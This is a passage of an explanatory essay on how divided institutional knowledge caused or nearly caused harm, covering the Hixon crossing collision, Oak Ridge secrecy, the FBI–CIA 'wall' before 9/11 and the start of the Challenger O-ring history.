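# Compartmentalised knowledge and institutional responsibility: how divided information causes harm, and who answers for it

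## How institutions divide knowledge and responsibility

An *information partition* is any arrangement, intended or not, in which different parts of an institution hold different information. Every sizeable organisation has partitions, and most do no harm. Sometimes, however, one part of an institution, or one of several firms and agencies sharing a job, causes a disaster that people elsewhere had the information to prevent. Investigators then have to establish who knew what and decide whether ignorance is an acceptable defence. A collision at a level crossing in Staffordshire, England, in January 1968 is a well-documented example. A public inquiry heard 63 witnesses over 41 days and traced the relevant facts almost person by person.

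### The collision at Hixon

At about 12.26 p.m. on Saturday 6 January 1968, an express from Manchester to London, carrying about 300 passengers at about 75 miles per hour, hit a road transporter on the level crossing at Hixon. The transporter was moving a 120-ton electrical transformer on a seven-mile journey from the English Electric Company's works at Stafford to a depot on a disused airfield. Three railwaymen in the locomotive and eight passengers died. The barrister Edward Gibbens, who led the inquiry, explained how the collision happened in the Ministry of Transport's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the Accident at Hixon Level Crossing* (1968).

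Since 1961 British Railways had been replacing gates and crossing-keepers with automatic half-barriers. Keepers were expensive, and Lagadec (2021) explains in *La catastrophe ferroviaire de Hixon* that the old system held up road traffic for at least three minutes. With the new barriers, a train triggered the sequence by running over a treadle, a switch on the track 1,000 yards from the crossing. Lights flashed for eight seconds, the barriers took another eight to come down, and the fastest permitted train arrived eight seconds after that. The designers deliberately gave road users only these 24 seconds so that motorists would learn that they could not beat the train. No railway signal protected the crossing. At the line's limit of 85 miles per hour, a 400-ton train needed 1,520 yards to stop, but a driver coming round the bend could not see the crossing until he was about 400 yards away.

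The transporter was 148 feet long, and the crossing measured 30 feet from the nearer barrier to the further rail, so the vehicle had to travel 178 feet to get clear. Its driver, B. H. Groves, had slowed to two miles per hour while his crew checked the clearance under the overhead wires. At that speed, 178 feet takes about 61 seconds. At his approach speed of four miles per hour, it would have taken 30. He needed to travel at about five miles per hour to clear the line in 24 seconds. Gibbens wrote six, but his own measurements give the lower figure. At the inquiry, a barrister suggested to A. D. Holland, the Ministry of Transport engineer in charge of routes for abnormal loads, that anyone with a pencil and paper could have worked this out. Holland agreed that it was not difficult, but nobody in his division had done it.

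The sum needs only two facts, the size and speed of the vehicle and the timing of the barriers. Before the collision the people involved held them like this:

| Party | What its people knew | What they lacked or left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Wynn and Sons, the haulier | How long and slow the transporters were; since a near miss in 1966, that a train followed the warning lights within seconds | Did not know about the telephone to the signal box; gave drivers no warning |
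| The two police constables escorting the load | That the load was wide and slow | Did not know the 24-second timing, the lack of signals or the telephone |
| British Railways | The timing and the stopping distances; since 1964, that slow vehicles were a special problem | Did not write to the heavy hauliers |
| Railway Inspectorate, in the Ministry of Transport | The timing and the lack of signals | Thought mainly of farm machinery; did not ask what traffic used the road |
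| Bridges Engineering Design Standards Division, in the same ministry | The size and speed of abnormal loads; that the crossing was automatic | Left the crossing out of the route it prescribed |
| English Electric | The size of the loads; that the crossing was automatic | Did not find out how the barriers worked |

Each barrier post held a telephone to the signal box, and a notice told drivers with "exceptional or heavy loads" to ring before crossing. One call would have prevented the collision. Neither Groves nor the constables saw the notice, although the constables had just driven past it three times. But Gibbens believed that Groves would have ignored the notice even if he had seen it, because the crossing did not worry him. Edward Clark, who managed the haulier's Manchester depot, testified that if someone had told him about the notice, he would have done nothing and left the matter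 to the driver. Bringing the information together would therefore not have been enough unless it reached someone who would recognise the danger and act on it.

### Why organisations divide what they know

Specialisation explains much of what the table shows. The ministry's bridges division prescribed routes for heavy loads to protect bridges, and it consulted British Railways only where a route involved a railway bridge. Neither British Railways nor the ministry's own Railway Inspectorate ever told the division where the automatic crossings were. This gap was not obvious to the division because its job was bridges.

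Attention is also limited. In 1967 there were about 850 journeys by the very largest loads in a country with 13 million registered vehicles, and officials designed the barriers around ordinary traffic, which was nearly all of it. The ministry circulated its technical requirements for automatic crossings to police forces, the hauliers' trade association and others, but the paragraph on telephones was on the sixth page. The Chief Constable of Staffordshire read only the covering letter and the explanatory note, which did not mention telephones. The sociologist Barry Turner, whose theory of disasters grew partly out of Hixon, thought such neglect came close to defining organisation. In a line reproduced in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, he wrote that organisations achieve coordination by persuading decision-makers that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration".

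Institutions also divide knowledge deliberately. A weapons laboratory keeps designs from most of its staff because any of them might be a spy. Hospitals bar employees from the records of patients they are not treating, and the law may require a bank to keep its takeover advisers from talking to its traders.

*Compartmentalisation* is the deliberate kind of partition, in which people learn only what their own task is judged to require ("need to know"). A *silo* is a unit whose information stays inside it through habit, structure or incentive, without any order to keep it secret. An employee who passed information out of a compartment would be breaking a rule. Nobody would mind if she passed it out of a silo, and people might well be grateful, but no one thinks to do it, or no one has the job of listening. Hixon involved only silos. It fits what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls *structural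 secrecy*, in which an organisation's structure hides information from its members without anyone intending it.

A person can lack information in three ways, one of which is not being told. The escorting constables relied on senior officers to pick out what mattered from the ministry's papers, but the senior officers had not done so.

Knowledge also stays divided when people do not ask for it, and the haulier's directors are the clearest case. On 8 November 1966 one of their lorries, carrying a crane, grounded on a new automatic crossing at Leominster. A railwayman told the driver, James Horton, that a train was due and would be seconds away once the lights flashed. The train was already too close to stop. Horton got back into his cab and drove the lorry clear just as the express went by. The directors wrote to British Railways and asked for comments. They believed that an express reached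 the crossing only 7 to 10 seconds after setting off the lights, when the real minimum was 24 seconds. A senior railway manager replied that the firm had created the hazard itself, and he did not mention the crossing telephone. The directors found his tone annoying and let the matter drop.

The remaining way to stay ignorant is to arrange not to be told. When people do this because not knowing is useful to them, for instance as a later defence, scholars call it *strategic ignorance*. Gibbens found none at Hixon. The Railway Inspectorate had a policy of not sending local bodies a questionnaire before its site meetings, but its officers explained that specific questions might distract people from volunteering something else. Gibbens was not persuaded that the policy was wise, but he did not suggest that the officers were avoiding an unwelcome answer. In all three kinds of ignorance, a witness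 will say "I did not know", and an investigator can tell them apart only by examining what the person did when there was still time to find out.

### Turner's theory of incubation

Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, used public inquiry reports to compare Hixon with two other British cases: the 1966 slide of a colliery waste tip onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and the 1973 fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man. He developed the argument in a book, *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), whose central claim is that such events build up over years. Tombs (1990) quotes a short statement of the condition Turner had in mind, which is that the relevant information does not reach the people with the power to act on it at the right time and in a form they can use.

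Turner's sequence begins with a state that everyone takes to be normal, in which people share beliefs about hazards and have precautions to match. During the *incubation period* that follows, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and people overlook or misunderstand them. A precipitating event then exposes the gap between the beliefs and reality, and the damage, which Turner called the onset, follows immediately. During rescue and salvage, people revise their beliefs in a hurried, improvised way. In the last stage, cultural readjustment, an inquiry reports and the institution rewrites its beliefs and rules to fit what happened.

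Hixon follows the sequence closely. The British public had come to believe that signals protected every gated crossing, which was never quite true. The incubation period ran from 1961, when the first automatic crossing opened, to the end of 1967, when there were 205. When officials drafted the roadside notice in 1963, they copied it from an obsolete type of crossing on little-used roads, where an awkward vehicle was likely to be a combine harvester. In 1966 the ministry's route section considered whether to mention automatic crossings on its prescribed routes, and decided that they were as obvious a hazard as traffic lights. Leominster came later that year. In November and December 1967 six of English Electric's abnormal loads went over the Hixon crossing without a collision. This was poor evidence of safety because only about 26 trains a day used the line. If the trains were evenly spaced,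 a vehicle that blocked the crossing for a minute would meet one roughly once in 55 trips.

The precipitating event was the express reaching the treadle while the transporter was across both tracks. Readjustment was quick. Within three days the haulier was printing on every driver's route sheet an instruction to contact the signal box. By November the Minister of Transport told Parliament that every order for a special load now required the telephone call (Hansard, 1968).

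Turner also listed what his three disasters had in common during incubation:

- rigid institutional beliefs
- "decoy" problems that drew attention away from a larger one
- neglect of complaints from outsiders
- difficulties in handling information
- strangers who made the hazard worse
- failure to comply with regulations
- a tendency to play down danger as it emerged

The decoy at Hixon was the motorist who zig-zags round a lowered barrier. Officials were so preoccupied with this risk that they cut the warning time to the minimum, which made the crossing more dangerous for slow-moving traffic.

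The Aberfan disaster followed a neglected complaint. Iain McLean, who has studied the disaster through official archives, records that the local council had complained about the danger from coal slurry tipped behind the Pantglas schools. An earlier slide, in 1944, had also left a visible scar on the mountainside. *Aberfan* (Petley, 2016) quotes the disaster tribunal's view that nobody should have started tipping there again without a complete survey, boreholes and proper drainage.

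One strength of the theory is that it explains how competent people can cause such a large disaster. In *Man-Made Disasters*, Turner argued that a small mistake near the centre of a hierarchy grows because the organisation carries it out as faithfully as it would a sound decision. The route section's choice in 1966 spread this way, as clerks copied it into one route after another. The crews who followed those routes could not tell that anything was missing.

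The boundary of incubation is harder to draw, because it depends partly on how finely one describes the hazard. Turner counted only events that people missed or misread. Where the sole cause was a bad response to a warning that people had recognised, he thought the event more likely to be an ordinary accident. Leominster could be classed either way. Noel Wynn, one of the haulier's directors, told the inquiry that he had understood the danger of a vehicle stuck on the line but had not thought of one moving slowly across it. On his description, the directors misread the warning. Gibbens replied that the two hazards "are not very different in kind", and on that description the directors had recognised the warning and done nothing.

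### Who could have known, and who must answer

So many people contributed a little to the Hixon collision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for all of it. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the *problem of many hands*. It gets worse when people confuse who could have known with who must answer for the harm.

J. H. Preston, English Electric's chief of heavy transport, could very easily have known. He passed the crossing almost every week and had checked its headroom and width for his company's loads. But he had no duty to instruct another firm's drivers, and Gibbens only called his lack of curiosity surprising and disappointing. The Chief Constable knew almost nothing about automatic crossings but was still answerable, because it was his job to instruct his constables.

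Responsibility is hardest to assign at the ministry. Between them, its two departments knew everything needed to foresee the collision. C. P. Scott-Malden, the civil servant who had headed its railways group, told the inquiry that the two pieces of knowledge "had to come together in one person's mind" and had not. The ministry's lawyers accepted responsibility collectively. Gibbens thought this proper, since far more officials had handled the subject over the years than were now available as witnesses. It was also much better than the National Coal Board's conduct after Aberfan. According to McLean, the Board wasted up to 76 days of inquiry time by refusing to admit a liability it had already accepted in private. But a collective admission leaves no particular official to explain the 1966 decision.

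Gibbens's own findings show how hard it is to rank responsibility. He called the default of the haulier's directors the principal factor in the disaster, but a few pages later he placed its origin in the oversight of the ministry and British Railways. Both findings can be right, because officials had created the danger and the directors had already had one near miss with it.

In deciding when ignorance excuses someone, Gibbens considered only people who were in a special position to know and had a duty to find out. He set aside the general public, most of whom had no idea how the barriers worked. He also declined to apply the civil law's standard of the "reasonable man", who never has an inexplicable oversight, and tried to judge each person from that person's position at the time. He did this partly to guard against *hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable than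 it was.

On that basis, the constables had a good excuse for missing the notice. It was not an official traffic sign, it stood at a bad angle, and nobody had told them to look for it. The Chief Constable had a partial excuse, because the document the ministry sent him looked as if it was meant for railway engineers, but he had failed in his duty to read what concerned his force. The directors had almost no excuse. They had a duty to their drivers, they had recently had a fright, and one more letter would have taken very little effort. Their fault was to stop asking in November 1966, and their ignorance in January 1968 followed from it. Good character does not excuse such a fault. The Aberfan tribunal, quoted in *Aberfan 50 years on* (Barnes, 2016), blamed "decent men, led astray by foolishness or by ignorance or by both".

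Relying on others' expertise can also excuse an institution, up to a point. The Ministry of Transport report clears British Railways of blame for accepting the inadequate notice, because railway officials were entitled to take the ministry's advice about road traffic. But they could not rely on the ministry for what they already knew. They had understood since 1964 that drivers of slow vehicles needed to use the telephone, yet they did not mention this when the country's best-placed haulier wrote to them about a lorry stranded in front of an express.

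## Deliberate secrecy at Oak Ridge and in US intelligence before September 2001

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, kept people ignorant as a matter of policy, whereas nobody at Hixon was trying to keep the crossing's timings from the haulier. The officers who enforced this policy had good reasons, as did the lawyers who, half a century later, put a barrier between American intelligence investigators and criminal prosecutors. In both cases a rule barred people from information they needed, though at Oak Ridge the rule was relaxed before anyone was hurt.

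### Groves's rule

Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took charge of the project in September 1942, wrote in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), that each man should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". His main aim was to prevent espionage, because a chemist who did not know what he was making could not tell anyone. Germany might have been building a bomb, and Groves distrusted the Soviet Union too. He also believed that the rule improved efficiency by making people stick to their own work. Goldberg (1995) notes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves thought the scientists' contribution crucial but only one of the project's many components. That may help to explain why he did not let their habits of open discussion determine the policy.

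Groves had strong support for secrecy. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the programme's leaders had transferred it to the Army in 1942 partly because they thought the Army could best enforce secrecy in wartime. In *Roosevelt’s letter to Groves*, the president wrote that the work had to be "even more drastically guarded" than other secret war developments.

At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, huge plants separated uranium-235, the explosive isotope, from the much more common uranium-238. Workers wore badges that showed their level of clearance. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History records that construction workers, junior engineers and metallurgical workers usually had low clearance and learned only what they needed to know. Bill Wilcox, a chemist at the Y-12 plant, recalled in the museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)* that staff had to call uranium "Tuballoy",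 under threat of imprisonment.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was the exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, did not much mind Groves's initial plan to put the scientists in uniform, but the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* reports that he stressed the need for free communication inside the laboratory. According to the laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), scientists were allowed to talk freely within the fence, and in exchange the Army cut the laboratory off from the outside world, including the project's other sites.

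This isolation caused trouble from the start. A June 1943 procedure allowed named representatives of Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory to discuss chemistry, metallurgy and certain nuclear properties, but not the design of weapons or of the reactors that would make plutonium. Forecasts of when bomb material would arrive were so vague and contradictory that the Los Alamos governing board called scheduling impossible. The board wanted a full-time representative at Oak Ridge, but in November 1943 it got only an agreement that Oppenheimer could visit.

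Free discussion at Los Alamos had both costs and benefits. Any member of the scientific staff could attend a weekly colloquium and come away with a fairly complete picture of the work. Hawkins and colleagues concede that the colloquium looked like the greatest security hazard among the laboratory's channels of communication, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, was in fact passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Richard Feynman, then a group leader in the theoretical division, describes a benefit in *Los Alamos From Below*. Army technicians were running the laboratory's calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to explain the project to them, they finished nine in three months. Feynman had also just replaced a distracted supervisor and begun running several problems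 at once, so the explanation can't account for all of the ninefold improvement. But he remembered the technicians inventing better methods and working through the night unsupervised.

Compartmentalisation did not make the rest of the project leakproof either. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reports, citing the declassified official history, that security staff opened more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorised disclosures.

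### The danger at the plant

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split and release two or three more. If enough of these neutrons split other nuclei, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. Neutrons escape through the surface of the material, so a compact lump loses fewer of them than a thin layer, and a large lump loses a smaller share than a small one. Batches that are each safe alone can become dangerous side by side. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily, so a solution can start a chain reaction with much less uranium than a bomb needs. In a factory, this would normally produce a burst of radiation that could kill people nearby, but a far smaller blast than a bomb's.

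Workers at Oak Ridge knew none of this. By Feynman's account, Los Alamos found this out while dealing with a different problem. The plant's chemists could not correctly measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained, although Los Alamos kept sending them instructions. Emilio Segrè, a senior physicist at Los Alamos, said he would have to go and watch. The Army refused, because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information at Los Alamos, and gave in only when he insisted that the measurements would never be right unless he went. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water, and asked whether they meant to handle the purified material in the same way. They said they did, and were astonished when he asked whether it would explode. The Army's first reaction was that this proved the policy right, since a little information had got in and now everyone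 was upset.

The officers had considered the danger. They knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much, but they did not know about the effect of water. Groves's rule relied on somebody judging what each worker needed to know, and here the people making that judgement did not know the relevant physics either.

Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the entire plant and note where uranium would collect. At Los Alamos, one group calculated safe limits for solutions and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder. Feynman then flew to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes stacked in one room but missed another stack on the other side of the same wall.

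Before the trip, Oppenheimer had given Feynman the names of people at Oak Ridge with the technical ability to understand the problem. If they were not at the meeting, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. They were all there, but the lieutenant escorting Feynman passed on an instruction from the colonel in charge to tell them only what to do, and nothing about how neutrons behave. Feynman replied that people could not obey rules they did not understand, and that "Los Alamos cannot accept the responsibility for the safety of the Oak Ridge plant" unless the plant's staff were fully informed. The colonel asked for five minutes to think, then agreed.

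Oak Ridge then formed small groups to make their own calculations, and the engineers began redesigning the plant. When Feynman returned some months later, they explained that no single stuck valve could now cause uranium to build up. He could not follow the drawings, so he pointed to a symbol that he thought might be a window and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and told him he was right. His choice had been lucky, but they found the fault because they now knew what to look for. A list of instructions from Los Alamos could not have covered this defect, because Feynman, the laboratory's own expert, could not see it in the drawings.

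Feynman told this to an audience some thirty years later, and he liked a good story. In the official history, Hawkins and colleagues confirm the isolation of the sites and the difficulty of getting anyone to Oak Ridge. They also record that Los Alamos made safety calculations for K-25, another Oak Ridge plant. But Dixon Callihan, who worked on the problem at Oak Ridge, qualifies the idea that nobody there had thought about chain reactions. In *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue* (Callihan, 1985), he was confident that K-25's designers recognised the hazard early and guarded against it as far as knowledge then allowed. K-25 also set up its own safety study in 1945, with experiments at Los Alamos early the next year.

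These accounts can both be true. K-25 separated uranium as a gas, whereas Feynman describes vats, solutions and repeated purification. That sounds more like the chemical work at Y-12, where Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* places his 1944 visit. The article comes from a local visitors' site and is weak evidence by itself, but the chemistry he describes fits. Staff at one Oak Ridge plant may well have known of the danger while staff at another did not.

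Feynman's claim that the plant "would have blown up" is too strong. Y-12 had an accidental chain reaction in June 1958, when enriched uranium solution ran into a drum. According to Los Alamos's *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000), it exposed eight workers to serious doses of radiation. All eight survived, and the building remained standing. Feynman is the main source for the ultimatum and the colonel's five minutes, though nothing in these histories contradicts him.

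### How a legal procedure became "the wall"

The barrier inside American intelligence began as a protection for civil liberties. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) lets a secret court approve wiretaps and searches against suspected agents of foreign powers. The government does not have to meet the usual standard for a criminal warrant, so prosecutors might be tempted to use the Act to avoid that standard. Courts had held that gathering intelligence must be the primary purpose of such surveillance. Justice Department lawyers feared that if prosecutors seemed to be directing it, judges would refuse warrants or throw out evidence.

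In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for contacts between the FBI and the Justice Department's criminal prosecutors. They required the FBI to notify prosecutors when an intelligence investigation turned up reasonable signs of a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could advise the investigators but could not direct or control them. The procedures did not cover information sharing between FBI agents.

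*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) describes how practice departed from the procedures. The Justice Department office that took warrant applications to the secret court assumed control of all information passing to prosecutors, though the procedures had not given it that role. It threatened to stop presenting the FBI's applications if it could not control what was shared. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could end a career. Agents came to believe, wrongly, that they could share nothing from FISA surveillance with colleagues on criminal cases, and then that the ban covered all intelligence.

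Late in 2000, after the FBI had admitted errors in dozens of its applications, the court made everyone who handled FISA material sign a statement about the restrictions. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, began marking its reports on Osama bin Laden with a warning that passing them to criminal investigators required permission. Three reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that the sharing Reno had ordered was not happening. Agents risked a reprimand if they shared too much, while sharing too little carried no risk that anyone could see at the time.

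### Al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar

Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar were two of the five men who hijacked American Airlines Flight 77 and flew it into the Pentagon, killing 184 people. The 9/11 Commission and the Justice Department's Inspector General both traced what the agencies knew about the two men. In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information Related to the September 11 Attacks* (2004), the Inspector General found at least five occasions when the FBI could have learned that they were in the United States.

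At the end of 1999 the NSA learned that men called Nawaf, Khalid and Salem, apparently al-Qaeda operatives, were about to travel to Kuala Lumpur. It reported the first names. Its own database held enough information to work out that Nawaf was probably Nawaf al-Hazmi, but the agency saw its job as answering other agencies' questions, and none of them had asked it to identify him.

By 5 January 2000 the CIA had a copy of al-Mihdhar's passport, with an American visa in it. An FBI agent on loan to the CIA's bin Laden unit drafted a message to tell the FBI. A CIA desk officer added a note to hold it, on the instructions of the unit's deputy chief. A few hours later the same officer wrote in a cable to CIA stations that the documents had gone to the FBI. The Inspector General found no evidence that they had. About a week later the agent asked whether to drop his draft or rewrite it, and nobody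 seems to have answered. None of those involved could later explain why the message was held.

The men flew on to Bangkok on 8 January, and the CIA lost track of them. On 15 January al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar landed in Los Angeles. The CIA's Bangkok station reported on 5 March that al-Hazmi had taken that flight. Again nobody told the FBI, or asked the State Department to put either man on its terrorist watchlist. The CIA's inspector general, in a summary released in 2007, estimated that 50 to 60 people had read at least one of six cables about the pair's travel. The CIA had not hidden the information from its own staff, and each person who read it could assume that somebody else had dealt with it.

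That spring the two men rented rooms in San Diego from an FBI informant. The informant mentioned his Saudi lodgers to his handler but gave only their first names, and the handler did not ask for more. Al-Mihdhar left the country on 10 June.

In October 2000 al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen, killing 17 sailors. The FBI's New York office ran the criminal investigation, which led to a planner known as Khallad. In January 2001 a joint CIA-FBI source said that a man in a surveillance photograph from Kuala Lumpur was Khallad. The man was actually al-Hazmi, but Khallad had been there too. The identification gave the CIA a reason to connect al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi with the *Cole* bombing, but the New York agents did not learn of it.

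On 11 June 2001 an FBI headquarters analyst and a CIA analyst met those agents in New York and showed them photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The agents wanted to know who the men in the photographs were and why anyone had been following them. They got al-Mihdhar's name and little else. The headquarters analyst believed that the NSA's markings stopped her from saying more. The CIA analyst knew about al-Mihdhar's American visa but did not mention it. He later told investigators that he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The headquarters analyst said she had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Two days after the meeting al-Mihdhar obtained a new American visa, and on 4 July he landed in New York.

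Another FBI analyst, on loan to the CIA, had been asked to reread the Kuala Lumpur file when she had time. On 21 August she found the cables on the two men's travel, and by the next day she knew from immigration records that al-Mihdhar had returned. Both men went on the watchlist on 24 August. On 28 August the headquarters analyst sent New York a request to find al-Mihdhar and marked it "routine", which allowed thirty days.

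A *Cole* investigator saw the request and asked to join the search. Lawrence Wright's *The Looming Tower* (2006) identifies him as Steve Bongardt. The analyst told him that the wall excluded him because he was a criminal investigator, and that he should destroy his copy of the request. He asked for a ruling from the FBI's national security lawyers. On 29 August the analyst replied that, according to the lawyers, only intelligence agents could look for al-Mihdhar or even sit in on an interview. Bongardt wrote back that "someday someone will die" and that the public would not understand.

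He was also right about the rules. The Commission found that he could have searched for al-Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* case, and that the NSA had already cleared its information to be shared with him. The lawyer the analyst had consulted denied giving the advice. The search went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The new agent checked local records and the hotel listed on al-Mihdhar's entry form, and on 11 September he sent a request to Los Angeles.

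The wall had no bearing on the CIA's silence in early 2000, because the passport copy and the Bangkok cable had not come from FISA surveillance and none of Reno's rules applied to them. By the summer of 2001 it mattered a good deal, but people were mostly following a mistaken idea of what it required.

### Did the clues only look important afterwards?

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, thought the Commission's own story undermined its conclusions. His *New York Times* review, "The 9/11 Report: A Dissent" (2004), argued that it is almost impossible to act effectively against something that has never happened before. Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's counterterrorist centre, objected in *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2011) to the way the Commission told the story. An inquiry that starts from the attack can pick out the few reports that pointed to it. Analysts at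 the time had those reports mixed in with a great many that led nowhere. The risk of hindsight bias weakens some of the criticism above, since two Saudi lodgers in San Diego were not suspicious in themselves and first names in an intercept gave analysts little to work with.

But some people recognised the important facts at the time. In January 2000, the FBI agent on loan to the CIA thought the bureau should know about the visa and wrote the message. The New York agents asked about al-Mihdhar in June 2001 and again in August. Wright reports that Ali Soufan, who led the *Cole* investigation, had been asking the CIA since November 2000 what it knew about Khallad and a meeting in South-East Asia, and got nothing useful. Soufan and the New York agents didn't need to foresee hijacked airliners to ask these questions, because they were looking for suspects in the murder of 17 sailors, and the agencies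 had the suspects' names.

It is much less certain that an answer would have stopped the attacks. The Commission thought that with more agents and a better plan, the FBI might have found the two men, who were living under their own names, and could have held them on immigration charges or as witnesses in the *Cole* case. Investigators starting in late August would have needed luck, the Commission said, but a search that began in January 2000 would have had twenty months.

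### What wider sharing cost

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 lowered the test for FISA surveillance, requiring only that gathering intelligence be "a significant purpose". A year later an appeal court held that FISA had never required the barrier. The Commission urged agencies to replace their "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" one. Among other changes, the State Department made many of its diplomatic cables searchable over the Defense Department's secret network.

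Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had access to that network. In 2010 she copied about 250,000 cables and several hundred thousand military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, and gave them to WikiLeaks. She needed almost none of the cables for her work on Iraqi militias. Their publication exposed people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence, and the State Department cut its database off from the network that November. The harm is hard to measure. General Robert Carr, who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage, told Manning's court martial that he could not point to anyone killed because of the leak. She received a 35-year sentence, which President Obama later commuted.

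Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an Air National Guard unit in Massachusetts and was not an intelligence analyst. From 2022 he posted secret documents, many about the war in Ukraine, to an online chat group. He was arrested in April 2023 and is serving 15 years. The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that the unit had encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings, under the slogan "know your why", so that they would see the point of keeping the network running. Feynman had the same idea about the young men at the calculating machines. The inspector general thought the briefings gave technicians more information than they needed to understand their jobs, and made it harder for anyone to question why one of them was reading intelligence.

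People in the unit had noticed Teixeira doing so. Several knew of one incident or another, and a few who knew more deliberately withheld the full details from security officials. One of the worst leaks of the sharing era went on longer because people didn't report what they knew.

Feynman's disclosure at Oak Ridge was much narrower than either of these. He told engineers and managers about one hazard in their plant, and the Army kept the rest of the bomb's design secret. Bongardt asked for even less, the file on one man his office was trying to find. AI companies that guard their methods face a similar choice about how much their safety staff need to see.

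### Who could insist

Feynman was 26 and, by his own description, nobody important. He got his way because Oppenheimer had told him beforehand what to say if Oak Ridge did not cooperate, and because the Army could not easily run the plant after the only people who understood the danger had refused to vouch for it. The colonel who had imposed the restriction was nearby and could lift it. If the colonel had refused and an accident had followed, everyone would have known that the decision was his.

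Bongardt probably knew more about al-Qaeda than anyone who turned him down. But he had no leverage, because the search could go ahead without him, and it did. His question to the lawyers and their answer both went through the analyst who had already refused him. His protest also went to her. She replied that she had not made the rules, which was true, and she had no power to waive them.

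## NASA and the losses of Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, rocket engineers argued for delaying the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in a discussion that lasted more than two hours. The shuttle took off the next morning and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. The commission concluded that the officials who approved the launch had known nothing about the argument the night before.

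### The joint

The shuttle had a booster rocket on each side. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. At each joint, a tongue on the upper case fitted into a groove on the lower one. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, a quarter-inch-thick rubber gasket called an O-ring sealed the joint, with a second O-ring behind it as a backup. Putty kept the hot gas off the rubber. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap between the steel parts and close it.

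Thiokol also expected the pressure to press the tongue and groove together. In 1977 its engineers filled a case with water under pressure and found that the steel bent apart, opening the gap by about a twentieth of an inch. The backup ring could then lose contact, so the first ring had to seal within a fraction of a second, before the joint opened. Cold made that harder. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack, and a warm one to shoving in a sponge.

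Marshall's engineers were the first to object. In October 1977 Leon Ray called leaving the design alone "unacceptable", and he later drafted two memos making the same objection, which his branch chief signed. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. Marshall's managers did not accept that the second ring might fail as a backup until December 1982, when they reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required most systems to survive a single failure, so the joint needed a waiver, which headquarters signed in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Glynn Lunney, who then managed the shuttle programme, testified that he still expected the second ring to work most of the time.

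### How the problem shrank on its way up

NASA cleared each mission through a Flight Readiness Review with four levels, with Level I at the top. At Level IV, the contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. Level III belonged to the project managers at the space centres. The manager for the boosters was Lawrence Mulloy at Marshall, which held several review boards of its own. Level II belonged to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, chaired the final Level I conference about two weeks before launch. A Mission Management Team took over 48 hours before launch, and its leaders asked everyone to report new problems.

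Flight 51-C, in January 1985, shows what could happen to bad news on this route. It was the coldest launch up to then, with the O-rings at an estimated 53°F. Hot gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between cases. In one, it left black, sooty grease around nearly a third of the circumference. The Rogers Commission reprinted the charts that Thiokol and Mulloy used to brief each successive board on the boosters:

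| Date (February 1985) | Meeting | Charts reprinted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Marshall's booster board | 26 |
| 12 | Marshall's shuttle projects board | 18 |
| 14 | Marshall's centre board | 1 |
| 21 | Level I, NASA headquarters | 2 |

In the first two meetings, Thiokol's engineers told Marshall that low temperature had made the damage more likely. Mulloy did not go into detail in either of the last two.

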